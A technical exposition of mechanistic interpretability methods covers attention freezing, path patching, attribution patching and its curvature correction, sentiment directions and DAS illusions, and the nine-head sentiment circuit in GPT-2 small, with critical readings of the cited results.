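$$\sum_j \left(A'_{ij} v'_j - A_{ij} v_j\right) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j) + \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\,v'_j$$

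The first sum on the right is the change in the information the head moves, and the second comes from the change in its attention pattern. Freezing the pattern removes the second sum.

Tigges and colleagues used frozen attention to measure how much sentiment Pythia-2.8b stores at commas. They replaced the value vectors at the commas with those from the paired story. Without freezing, they point out, the model could avoid attending to the commas. Suppose, for example, that a head puts half its attention on a comma whose value contributes +2 towards "excited", and the rest on a token that contributes nothing. The head's output is +1. If a patch changes the comma's value to −2 and the head's attention to the comma drops to 0.1, the output becomes −0.2. With attention frozen at 0.5, it becomes −1. The unfrozen patch therefore makes the comma look considerably less important than it was in the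 original run.

Freezing attention hides any effect that information has by changing where heads attend. In the two-name task, some heads steer the name-copying heads by altering their queries, and an experiment with frozen attention would miss that influence entirely. The problem is probably smaller in the mood stories. Both versions of a story use the same names, so a head that finds the right comma by following the name is unlikely to attend elsewhere when the attitudes flip.

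Frozen attention fixes only the attention weights and lets changed values flow through, while path patching fixes the entire output of all other heads. Tigges and colleagues sometimes combined the two ideas. To isolate the phrases before the commas, they froze the attention patterns and also the value vectors at the punctuation.

### Automating the search

In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the backward search with a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It treats the model as a graph, with an edge from one component to another wherever the first can send information to the second. Starting at the output, it patches one edge at a time with the value from a corrupted prompt. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge by leaving the corrupted value in place. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit.

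This removes the need for a person to read attention patterns during the search, but the threshold is still arbitrary. Redundancy also remains a problem. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, ACDC cuts the first one it tests because the other can replace it, then keeps the second because no replacement is left. Which head stays in the circuit therefore depends on the order of testing.

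The method is also slow. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and ACDC needs a run of the model for each one it tests. (They are not the Zhang and Wang of the earlier patching papers.)

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces these runs with an estimate. Let $M$ be the logit difference, $a$ an activation and $\delta$ the change a patch would make to it. The true effect $\Delta$ and its first-order estimate $\hat{\Delta}$ are

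$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which the logit difference changes with each number in the activation. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant throughout the patch. A single backward pass, which is also used in training, gives the gradients for all activations at once. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of these methods, the whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The sweep over 144 heads and 19 positions therefore takes three passes instead of the 2,736 patched runs needed to do it exactly.

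Edge attribution patching, from Syed and colleagues, applies the same estimate to connections. The score of the edge from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$ is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{u \to v} = \delta_u \cdot \nabla_{\mathrm{in}(v)} M$$

The program then keeps the edges with the largest scores. Zhang and Wang scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one graphics processor.

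A gradient taken at one point can mislead if the logit difference is flat there and steep a little further on. Hanna and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced the single gradient with an average over several points $z_1, \dots, z_S$ between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{u \to v} = \delta_u \cdot \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \nabla_{\mathrm{in}(v)} M(z_k)$$

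This variant was meant to find circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour more faithfully. It took 4.9 seconds on the same GPT-2 small test. Zhang and Wang note that it moves all the senders together along the line between the prompts, so each score mixes an edge's own effect with its interactions with the rest. An exact version for single heads moves one head at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, using ten points per head would require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one processor for a single task.

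### When the linear estimate fails

Errors in the linear estimate affect later circuits found by gradient methods, but not those of Tigges and colleagues, who used exact path patching. Zhang and Wang set out to measure how large these errors are and where they come from.

Their starting point is the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

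$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes. In an invented example, $M(a) = a + \tfrac{1}{2}a^2$ depends on one number, which a patch changes from 0 to 2. The gradient at 0 is 1, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 2. The true effect is 4, and the second-order term accounts for the difference. If the function were $M(a) = a - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2$, the estimate would still be 2 but the true effect would be 0, so a component with no effect would look important.

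Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the layers after the patch, rather than from the component under study (for instance, a neuron's curved activation function). The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting neurons by their local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

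Their own correction computes $\delta^{\top} H \delta$ for the whole network with one extra backward pass, without building the full matrix $H$. If the patch is too large for one step, they split it into $K$ smaller ones and correct each. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. This table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the year task, the model has to complete a date with a later year than the one in the prompt.

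| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, two names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |

The correction works very well in some rows and hardly at all in others. For Pythia-410M on the two-name task, the one-step version overshot and more than doubled the error. According to the main text, one step cuts the top-five error for attention heads by 72–90%, but those percentages match the appendix's figures for the median error over all heads. In the full table of top-five errors, one step cuts the error by about 4% to 92% where it helps.

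The factual and year prompts were also corrupted more harshly than the sentiment pairs. Zhang and Wang replaced the third token with a random one from the vocabulary, whereas they exchanged names as normal in the two-name prompts. When they swapped one landmark for another in factual prompts instead, the one-step correction reduced the average error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M. They did not test a sentiment task, so the closest comparison is the two-name rows, where attribution patching without correction was off by roughly a fifth for the most important components.

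An error of that size can make a search miss an important head. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest effect of all 144 heads on the two-name task. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, it copies information about a name to the token after it. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 instead of the true 0.765 and ranked it 27th. A one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The correction barely changed the overall ranking, so it mostly helped with heads near the boundary of the circuit. With a cut-off of 20 heads, attribution patching found 95% of the right ones and the corrected version found all of them.

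To avoid correcting every component, Zhang and Wang compute a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\left|\delta^{\top} H \delta\right|}{2\,\left|\hat{\Delta}\right|}$$

In the invented case above, the score is 1, meaning that the error is as large as the estimate. Head 4.11 scored 1.32. The score is sensitive but not precise. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged were that far off. This is tolerable for a screening step because a false positive requires only some extra computation.

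Zhang and Wang also scored edges with the five-step correction and compared the resulting circuits with those from edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradients variant. The corrected scores beat both methods in five of six settings on two benchmark measures of how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the two-name task, where the integrated-gradients variant did much better on one measure and plain edge attribution patching did best on the other.

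## The sentiment direction in the residual stream

The heads have to carry to the last word of a movie review some information that distinguishes "incredible" from "horrible". Tigges and colleagues argue that most of this information lies along a single direction in the residual stream, with positive text towards one end and negative text towards the other. If $d$ is a unit vector along that direction, the projection $d \cdot x_j$ reduces the residual stream $x_j$ at token $j$ to one number, the sentiment activation. A head that preserves this number can pass sentiment from one token to another while dropping nearly everything else about the word. Their claim is a special case of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store properties of text as directions.

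### Five ways to find it

All five methods start from the residual stream at the adjective in the movie-review prompts, one layer at a time. Write $a_x$ for that vector in prompt $x$, and $P$ and $N$ for the sets of positive and negative prompts. The simplest method takes the difference between the two averages:

$$d_{\mathrm{MD}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_x - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a_x$$

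K-means doesn't use the labels. It sorts the vectors into two clusters, with centres $c_0$ and $c_1$ that make the squared distances to the nearest centre as small as possible, and the direction is $c_1 - c_0$. Principal component analysis (PCA) also ignores the labels and picks the direction along which the vectors vary most. Logistic regression does use them. It fits a classifier

$$\Pr(\text{positive} \mid a_x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot a_x}}$$

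and takes $w / \lVert w \rVert$ as the direction.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, works differently. It pairs each positive prompt $x^+$ with a negative one $x^-$, swaps their values along a candidate direction $\theta$, and runs the rest of the model. Gradient descent then adjusts $\theta$ to make the swap change the answer as much as possible:

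$$d_{\mathrm{DAS}} = \arg\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = 1} \sum_{(x^+,\,x^-)} \left[\mathrm{LD}_\theta(x^- \leftarrow x^+) - \mathrm{LD}_\theta(x^+ \leftarrow x^-)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{LD}_\theta(x^- \leftarrow x^+)$ is the logit difference on the negative prompt after its value along $\theta$ is replaced with the positive prompt's. Unlike the other four methods, which use only the activations, DAS also uses the output.

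### How far the methods agree

The cosine similarity of two directions is 100% if they point the same way and 0% if they are at right angles. Tigges and colleagues found such high values in GPT-2 small that they described the five results as noisy approximations of one direction. The 2024 version adds more models, and the agreement is much weaker in some of them. These figures are all for the first layer:

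| Pair of methods | GPT-2 small | Pythia-2.8b | Qwen-1.8B | Gemma-2B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression and mean difference | 99.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| K-means and mean difference | 83.1% | 95.7% | 69.9% | 84.9% | 49.5% |
| K-means and regression | 79.4% | 95.1% | 68.5% | 45.8% | 47.6% |
| DAS and regression | 87.1% | 86.1% | 80.3% | 51.1% | 68.8% |
| DAS and k-means | 72.6% | 82.4% | 58.5% | 55.0% | 29.5% |

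A similarity of 99.1% corresponds to an angle of about 8°, and 29.5% to about 73°. Random directions scored 5% or less, so even the lowest figure in the table is well above chance.

If the two k-means clusters matched the positive and negative labels exactly, k-means would give the same direction as the mean difference. In StableLM-3B the similarity between the two directions is only 49.5%, so k-means must have grouped many of the adjectives by something other than sentiment. The near-perfect match between regression and mean difference is less impressive than it looks, because both methods use the same labels and the same few dozen words, so any peculiarities of those words affect both.

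The methods can have low similarity to each other even if they are all estimating a single underlying direction. If each method finds the true direction plus an error of equal length, and the errors are at right angles to it and to each other, any two estimates are 50% similar, though each is 71% similar to the true direction. Errors of that size are quite possible with so few adjectives and so many dimensions. But the results for Gemma-2B and StableLM-3B are equally consistent with several distinct directions that all correlate with sentiment, so the claim of one shared direction is considerably safer for GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8b.

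The directions track sentiment in ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues projected tokens from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, onto each direction and asked GPT-4 to label a sample in context. Among the top and bottom 0.1% of activations in Gemma-2B, the k-means direction agreed with GPT-4 on 92.8% of tokens and the DAS direction on 92.9%, although the two directions had a similarity of only 55%. In GPT-2 small, the five agreement rates ranged from 80.8% to 90.5%. The 2024 version gives the same five rates for Pythia-2.8b, so one of the two sets is probably mislabelled. Most tokens had activations in the middle of the range, and GPT-4 called these neutral.

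Another test checked whether clusters learned from adjectives also sort other words. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues got 100% accuracy on unseen adjectives before the first layer and 83.3% on verbs. Accuracy on adverbs in a new template ("The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination. The traveller felt very") was at chance before the first layer and rose to 84.2% at layer 6. Accuracy on the unseen adjectives had dropped to 33.3% by the end of the model. A sentiment direction is therefore specific to a layer, and the projection at a negated word can change sign between layers.

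### Patching and ablating along a direction

A direction that correlates with sentiment may still play no part in the model's answer. To test this, researchers use directional patching, which replaces the activation's value along $d$ with the value from another prompt and leaves everything at right angles to $d$ alone:

$$a' = a + \left(d \cdot a_{\mathrm{source}} - d \cdot a\right) d$$

In two dimensions, with $d = (1, 0)$, an activation of $(2, 3)$ and a source of $(-1, 7)$ give $(-1, 3)$. Directional ablation uses the average projection $\mu$ over a dataset instead of a value from one source:

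$$a' = a + \left(\mu - d \cdot a\right) d$$

Tigges and colleagues fitted directions in Pythia-1.4b on the training adjectives and patched along them in movie reviews with unseen adjectives. They also tried the same directions on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with each phrase placed after "Review Text:" and the model choosing between "Positive" and "Negative". They first removed the 17% of phrases that the model got wrong. A shift of 100% in this table means a full reversal of the logit difference, so the figures are shares of the gap:

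| Direction | Movie reviews, shift | Movie reviews, flips | Treebank, shift | Treebank, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| DAS, 2 dimensions | 110.4% | 95.5% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| DAS, 3 dimensions | 110.2% | 95.5% | 35.9% | 39.4% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
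| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

On the movie reviews, each fitted direction flips most answers, while random directions flip none. These flip rates are all multiples of 1/22, which is consistent with a test of only 22 prompts, so a single prompt could change a rate by 4.5 percentage points. The table also reports each method's result at its best layer, which somewhat inflates every figure.

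The Treebank columns matter more because they test the directions on phrases written by people, whereas the directions came from one rigid template. DAS flips more than half of the answers, which the researchers call a remarkable generalization. The other methods flip between 12% and 17%. Most of the main result therefore depends on DAS, and on whether a direction trained for its effect is a fair measure of what the model does.

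DAS can also search for a subspace of several dimensions, which should help if sentiment needs more than one. Adding dimensions made almost no difference to the shift on the movie reviews and gave worse results on the Treebank. In a wider sweep in GPT-2 small, extra dimensions improved results on the training adjectives but not on a mood task with varying adverbs, so they seem to fit details of the template. This suggests that one dimension captures what the tasks share, although Tigges and colleagues suspect that the feature could split into more specific kinds of sentiment.

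They also repeated the Treebank test layer by layer, adding "Overall the movie was very" after the text and comparing "good" with "bad" as the answer. In GPT-2 small, three Pythia models, Gemma-2B and Qwen-1.8B, patching tended to work best near the middle layers. They argue that if the direction were only a property of individual words, patching should work best at the first or last layer. They speculate that models form abstract concepts in the middle layers. The result may also have a simpler explanation. In early layers, the residual stream at a word has little information about its context. By the late layers, the attention heads have already moved what they need to the last token, so patching earlier positions comes too late to affect the answer.

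### Removing sentiment from whole reviews

To test the direction on longer text, the researchers took 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative IMDB reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly and ablated the DAS direction at every token in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. On Treebank sentences, the same ablation cut accuracy to 62% and the logit difference by 71%. Ablating the direction only at commas reduced accuracy by nearly half as much.

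Every review was classified correctly at the start, so any disturbance could only lower the score. Removing random directions is a good check on this, and it changed both measures by less than 1% in the Treebank sentences. The loss therefore depends on which direction the researchers remove, not just on in how many places they intervene. However, both experiments used DAS directions, so the same question applies to them as to the patching results.

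### Activation addition

Activation addition, a technique from Turner and colleagues, pushes the stream along a direction without taking a value from any other prompt:

$$a' = a + c\,d$$

Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small an opening in which the writer claims to have loved a film and then breaks off at "just very...". While the model wrote its continuation, they added the sentiment direction to the first layer with increasingly negative values of $c$. The text gradually became more negative, and by $c = -17$ it was extremely negative but not completely incoherent. GPT-4 again labelled the text.

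This result shows that the direction can affect free writing as well as a choice between two lists of words. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because it comes from a single prompt and a large enough $c$ puts the stream in states that ordinary text may never produce. The researchers share this concern but find the smooth transition and the patching results somewhat reassuring.

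### The dormant pathway

The main objection to directions found by DAS is that patching along one can change the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen when a direction combines two unrelated parts:

$$v_{\mathrm{illusory}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\mathrm{disconnected}} + v_{\mathrm{dormant}}\right)$$

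The disconnected part differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect anything later in the model. The dormant part could change the output, but it has the same value in both prompts. Patching along either part alone therefore leaves the output unchanged. Patching along their sum can change it, because the difference in the disconnected part moves the activation along the dormant part.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The signal travels through $h_3$, while $h_1$ is disconnected from the output and $h_2$ is dormant, staying at 0 for every input. When $x = 1$, patching in the value from an input of 5 along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden values to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. But replacing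 $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely gives $(5, 0, 1)$ and an output of 1, so neither value was carrying the signal to the output.

Ablation can be just as misleading. If the average input is 0, ablating the same direction turns $(x, 0, x)$ into $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output is 0 for every $x$. The signal disappears even though it never passed through that direction. The drop to 57% on IMDB doesn't by itself rule out this kind of effect.

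Makelov and colleagues found the problem in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. They trained a DAS direction to change which name the model treats as coming first, using the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little. Patching along this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP activation raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the drop shrank to 13.5%. The MLP's output matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected from the output, and DAS can use them to build such a direction. They could find an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

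Their results in the residual stream were more encouraging. Patching along a DAS direction at the last token after layer 8 lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, or by 127.5% without the part of the direction that the name-copying heads don't read. The DAS direction had a similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention was most sensitive. Everything a layer adds at a token goes into that token's residual stream, so earlier components cannot bypass a patch there as they can bypass an MLP. The sentiment directions are also in the residual stream, so a purely illusory result is less likely.

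In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the definition of an illusion. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition, so the test can reject explanations that its proposers would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the examples with moving the field forward.

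Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's three hidden axes would make the illusory direction the faithful one and turn the other two into a disconnected and dormant pair. The labels in that example therefore depend on the choice of axes. But they argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, for example an MLP with the residual stream. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating heads contains a pair of subspaces whose effects happen to cancel. Geiger, who co-authored the reply, and Nanda, who co-authored the objection, both co-authored the sentiment paper.

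### Why a part can beat the whole

The DAS score of 109.8% on the movie reviews is odd because it means that one direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than the entire stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that the code behind the score patches every position in a layer. Replacing the whole stream at all those positions gives exactly 100%, because the rest of the model then runs as it would on the other prompt.

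They explain this with a linear approximation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two prompts' activations at one location, and $w$ the gradient of the output there. Patching along $d$ changes the output by about

$$e(d) = (d \cdot w)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

and the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching everything, $w \cdot \Delta$. A single direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the answer back. In their two-dimensional example, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The whole change has an effect of 1, and so does the direction of $\Delta$ itself. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and the one perpendicular to it has −0.207. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, the whole change has no effect, but the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. That is the dormant pathway again.

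DAS tends to pick such in-between directions because its objective rewards a larger effect without limit. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in up to fourteen models, including the sentiment templates. At the last token after the final layer, DAS trained with cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicting a label) typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of replacing the whole state, depending on the model. When they trained it to match the whole-state effect instead, the result was typically within about 3% of that target. The model's prediction depends entirely on the state at that location, so working in the residual stream doesn't prevent inflated scores.

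The exaggeration can be much larger at a single word. On a movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the whole residual stream at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of switching the prompt, while patching only the DAS direction there produced 86%. Freezing attention removed most of the excess, so the DAS patch had worked mainly by making later heads attend more to the verb.

The simpler methods avoid much of this problem. A dormant direction has, by definition, about the same value in positive and negative prompts, so it cancels out of the mean difference. Patching along the mean difference therefore can't push the stream along a dormant direction as DAS can, at least at the adjectives where the researchers fitted it. The protection is weaker at verbs or in Treebank phrases, where the activations differ in other ways. Patching along the mean difference still moved the movie-review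 answers by 73.9% of the gap, and the k-means direction, which was found without labels, moved them by 67.2%. These results are strong evidence that the model uses information along these directions.

On the Treebank, the equivalent figures are 27.5% and 22.1%, with flip rates of 17.4% and 14.8%. Some of what DAS adds to these figures may be real, because a direction fitted to the output may also be a better estimate of what later layers read, but the published numbers don't separate this from illusion. Training DAS to match the whole stream's effect, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did, would be a fairer test than training it to produce the largest effect possible. Until that test is run, the lower figures are the safer estimate of how well a direction from 55 adjectives generalizes to natural text.

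### One direction with two ends, or two directions

A positive value along the sentiment direction could mean more praise or less criticism. The model might have one scale from bad to good, or separate directions for positive and negative words. Tigges and colleagues consider the distinction ill-defined, because they also found a direction that responds to any emotionally charged word, good or bad. Call that valence direction $x$ and the sentiment direction $y$. The two descriptions are then interchangeable:

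$$p = x + y, \quad n = x - y \qquad \Longleftrightarrow \qquad x = \frac{p + n}{2}, \quad y = \frac{p - n}{2}$$

Suppose "wonderful" is at $x + y$, "dreadful" at $x - y$ and "table" at zero. If $x$ is emotional charge and $y$ is sentiment, "wonderful" is charged and good, while "dreadful" is charged and bad. We can also describe the same three points in the same plane using $p = x + y$ and $n = x - y$, so that "wonderful" has one unit of $p$ and "dreadful" has one unit of $n$.

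The movie-review prompts can't distinguish between the two descriptions. Every adjective in them is supposed to be charged, so the valence part is the same for positive and negative adjectives, and the mean difference is $p - n = 2y$ under either description. It would be more useful to test what later heads respond to. If a head responds to changes along $y$ but not along $x$, a single scale describes its input better. A head that responds only to $n$ would be better described as a detector of negative words.

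## The nine-head circuit for movie reviews in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues describe a circuit of nine attention heads, out of 144 in GPT-2 small, that favours "great" as the next word after "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Some heads attend directly from the last word to "incredible" and "enjoyed". Others first collect the sentiment at the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own, and later heads read it from there. The researchers had initially guessed that the model used only the direct route.

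### From "incredible" to "great"

Four tokens matter here: the adjective at position 6, the verb at 9, the second "movie" at 17 and "is" at 18. Sentiment travels between them in this order:

1. **Layers 0 to 5.** The streams at "incredible" and "enjoyed" contain positive sentiment from the start, because positive and negative words have different starting vectors. None of the nine heads is in these layers.
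2. **Layers 6 and 7.** At the second "movie", heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 attend back to the adjective and the verb and add their sentiment to the stream at "movie". These heads are the summary writers.
3. **Layers 8 and 9.** At "is", heads 8.5 and 9.10 attend to the second "movie" and bring the sentiment forward. These are the summary readers. Head 9.2 also reads from "movie", but it takes sentiment directly from the adjective as well.
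4. **Layers 10 and 11.** Heads 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 attend from "is" straight to the adjective and the verb. These are the direct sentiment readers.
5. **Output.** The stream at "is" now contains sentiment from both routes, and the final matrix turns it into higher scores for "great" and the other positive answers.

The first "movie" could not serve the same purpose as the second because it comes before the adjective. Attention heads cannot read from later tokens, so the residual stream there cannot contain the reviewer's opinion. "It", the full stop, "Conclusion", the colon and "This" also come after both sentiment words, but the writer heads' output had no comparable effect at those or any other positions. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the model writes sentiment specifically to "movie", and they see this as an example of a model gathering information about a thing at one token for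 later use.

They also found that the answer did not depend on what other components write at the adjective or the verb. They describe the circuit's first step as identifying the sentiment-laden words, but this evidence suggests that the words' starting vectors are enough for that, at least in a template where "incredible" always means praise.

### How the search found the nine heads

In the first round of path patching, with the final residual stream as receiver, patching any of four heads (10.4, 9.2, 10.1 and 8.5) reduced the logit difference by 5% or more. Measured by value-weighted attention from "is", heads 10.4, 9.2 and 10.1 attended most to the adjective and the verb, while 8.5 attended mainly to the second "movie". Head 9.2 also gave some attention to "movie".

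In the second round, the researchers patched earlier heads into 8.5 and 9.2, the two heads that read from "movie". Heads 7.1 and 7.5 stood out. Both attend from "movie" mainly to the adjective and the verb, and patching their output to 8.5 and 9.2 shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4% respectively. A third round with lower thresholds, whose values the researchers do not give, added one weaker head of each kind.

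| Head | Attends from | Attends mainly to | Role | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | second "movie" | adjective, verb | summary writer | third pass |
| 7.1 | second "movie" | adjective, verb | summary writer | second round (7%) |
| 7.5 | second "movie" | adjective, verb | summary writer | second round (4%) |
| 8.5 | "is" | second "movie" | summary reader | first round |
| 9.10 | "is" | second "movie" | summary reader | third pass |
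| 9.2 | "is" | adjective, second "movie" | reads both | first round |
| 10.1 | "is" | adjective, verb | direct sentiment reader | first round |
| 10.4 | "is" | adjective, verb | direct sentiment reader | first round |
| 11.9 | "is" | adjective, verb | direct sentiment reader | third pass |

The labels differ slightly between the two versions of the paper. In 2023 Tigges and colleagues called only 8.5 a summary reader at this point in the text, but in 2024 they also gave 9.2 that label. Their diagram puts 9.2 in a separate class, "mixed reader", which matches its attention better. The diagram omits head 6.4, so it shows only eight heads.

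Tigges and colleagues define a sentiment summarizer, which they also call a summary writer, as a head that changes what a later head copies, not where that head attends. A change in what is copied is the more natural explanation for the 7% and 4%, because the second "movie" is in the same place in every prompt and there is no obvious reason for a negative review to change where a reader attends. The figures do not establish this on their own, since a patch into a reader's whole input would include both effects.

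### The sweep over layers and positions

The researchers also ran ordinary activation patching over every layer and token position, copying activations from the original run into the flipped run. In the residual stream, the adjective and the verb were the most important positions. The second "movie" also mattered, in layers 8 and 9.

These are the layers where a circuit of this kind should make "movie" important. Before layer 6, none of the three heads that write to the "movie" position has done so. After layer 9, all the heads that read from that position have done so, and changing its residual stream should have little effect. The sweep is a useful check on the path-patching results because it doesn't depend on interpreting attention patterns, although the same researchers ran it on the same template.

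Tigges and colleagues report that, in the sweep over attention output, only the second "movie" matters. Taken literally, this conflicts with their circuit, because six of the nine heads write their output at "is", and that output raises the score of "great". They probably mean that "movie" is the only important position before the last token. If so, the result supports the circuit well, since it shows no sign of a third route through the comma, the full stop or "Conclusion".

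Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, offers a rough comparison by patching whole layers of the same model on a wider range of sentences. When a negative word replaced a positive one, patches at that word had the largest effects in layers 0 to 3, peaking in layer 0. This agrees with the finding that a single word's sentiment is available almost from the start of the model.

For sentences in which context changes the sentiment, such as those with negation or sarcasm, Hatua reports that most of the effect comes from layers 8 to 11. The six readers are in those layers, but this is weak support for the circuit because Hatua measured sentiment with a classifier attached to the last layer. A patch in layer 11 changes the classifier's input almost directly, whatever the layer normally does. The results are also hard to reconcile. Reportedly, seven of the 15 types of context have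 their strongest effect in layers 0 to 2, yet 13 of the 15 have layers 9, 10 and 11 as their top three. If the second figure is right, at most two types can peak in the early layers.

No type of context peaked in layers 4 to 7, where the summary writers are. This is only weak evidence against the circuit, because the writers have small effects even on their own template, and an experiment on whole layers with different sentences could easily miss them.

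### Patching the circuit at the two sentiment words

To validate the circuit, Tigges and colleagues patched all of it at the adjective and the verb, first along only the sentiment direction and then along all directions. Their description is brief, but the patch presumably changed what the nine heads read at those two words, since the output of components there makes no difference.

| Patch at the adjective and the verb | Cases that flipped | Drop in logit difference |
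|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction only | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| All directions | 97% | 75% |

In both rows the percentage of flipped cases is higher than the percentage drop, which is hard to explain if the drop is an ordinary percentage change. A flip would then require a fall of more than 100%, so the 3% of cases that did not flip in the second row would have had to move the wrong way by more than 700% on average. In the first row, the cases that did not flip would have had to become about 8% more confident in the original answer, even though the patch put in the opposite sentiment.

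The problem disappears if the drop is instead a share of the gap between the two prompts' logit differences, so that 100% means a full reversal. For logit differences of +3 and −3, patching along the sentiment direction would bring the average to about −0.3, just past zero, and a little over half the cases flip. Patching along all directions would bring it to −1.5, and nearly all cases flip. This reading is an inference from the arithmetic, since the researchers do not state the scale for this test. They do use a full reversal as 100% when they report the effects of patching along single directions.

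Patching the sentiment direction alone produces 73% of the full patch's effect on the logit difference (54.8 out of 75), which fits the researchers' conclusion that this direction is responsible for most of what the circuit does. The figure may be too high if they found the direction with DAS, which trains a direction for its effect and can therefore exaggerate that effect.

The other 27% comes from ways the words differ outside the sentiment direction. Some of this could come from the identity of the word, since the answer words are also among the adjectives and a head could copy them. A test with adjectives that never appear as answers would show how much the direct readers depend on copying.

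The 97% flip rate is the best evidence that these nine heads matter. If the patch changed only the input to these heads, the other 135 heads and the MLPs at the original words still had those words as input, yet they almost never preserved the original answer. A quarter of the gap remained, so these other components did have some effect, and Tigges and colleagues accept that they probably missed some circuitry. They suggest that sentiment may be spread over many components, or that other components may compensate for the ones an experiment disrupts.

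The validation also does not test the circuit's faithfulness, because the rest of the model was running throughout. Neither version of the paper reports running the nine heads alone, with everything else ablated. The heads may well depend on components that behave identically on both prompts. Patching cannot reveal such components, and without them the model might not produce "great" or "terrible" at all.

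### How much goes through "movie"

The summary route is the most interesting part of the circuit, but it appears to be small. If the effects of heads 7.1 and 7.5 add up, they total 11%. For prompts with logit differences of +3 and −3, that is a change of 0.66 if the 11% is a share of the gap between the prompts, or 0.33 if it is a percentage change in the logit difference. Patching the whole circuit at the sentiment words changes the logit difference by 4.5, so the measured part of the route through "movie" accounts for between 7% and 15% of the circuit's effect.

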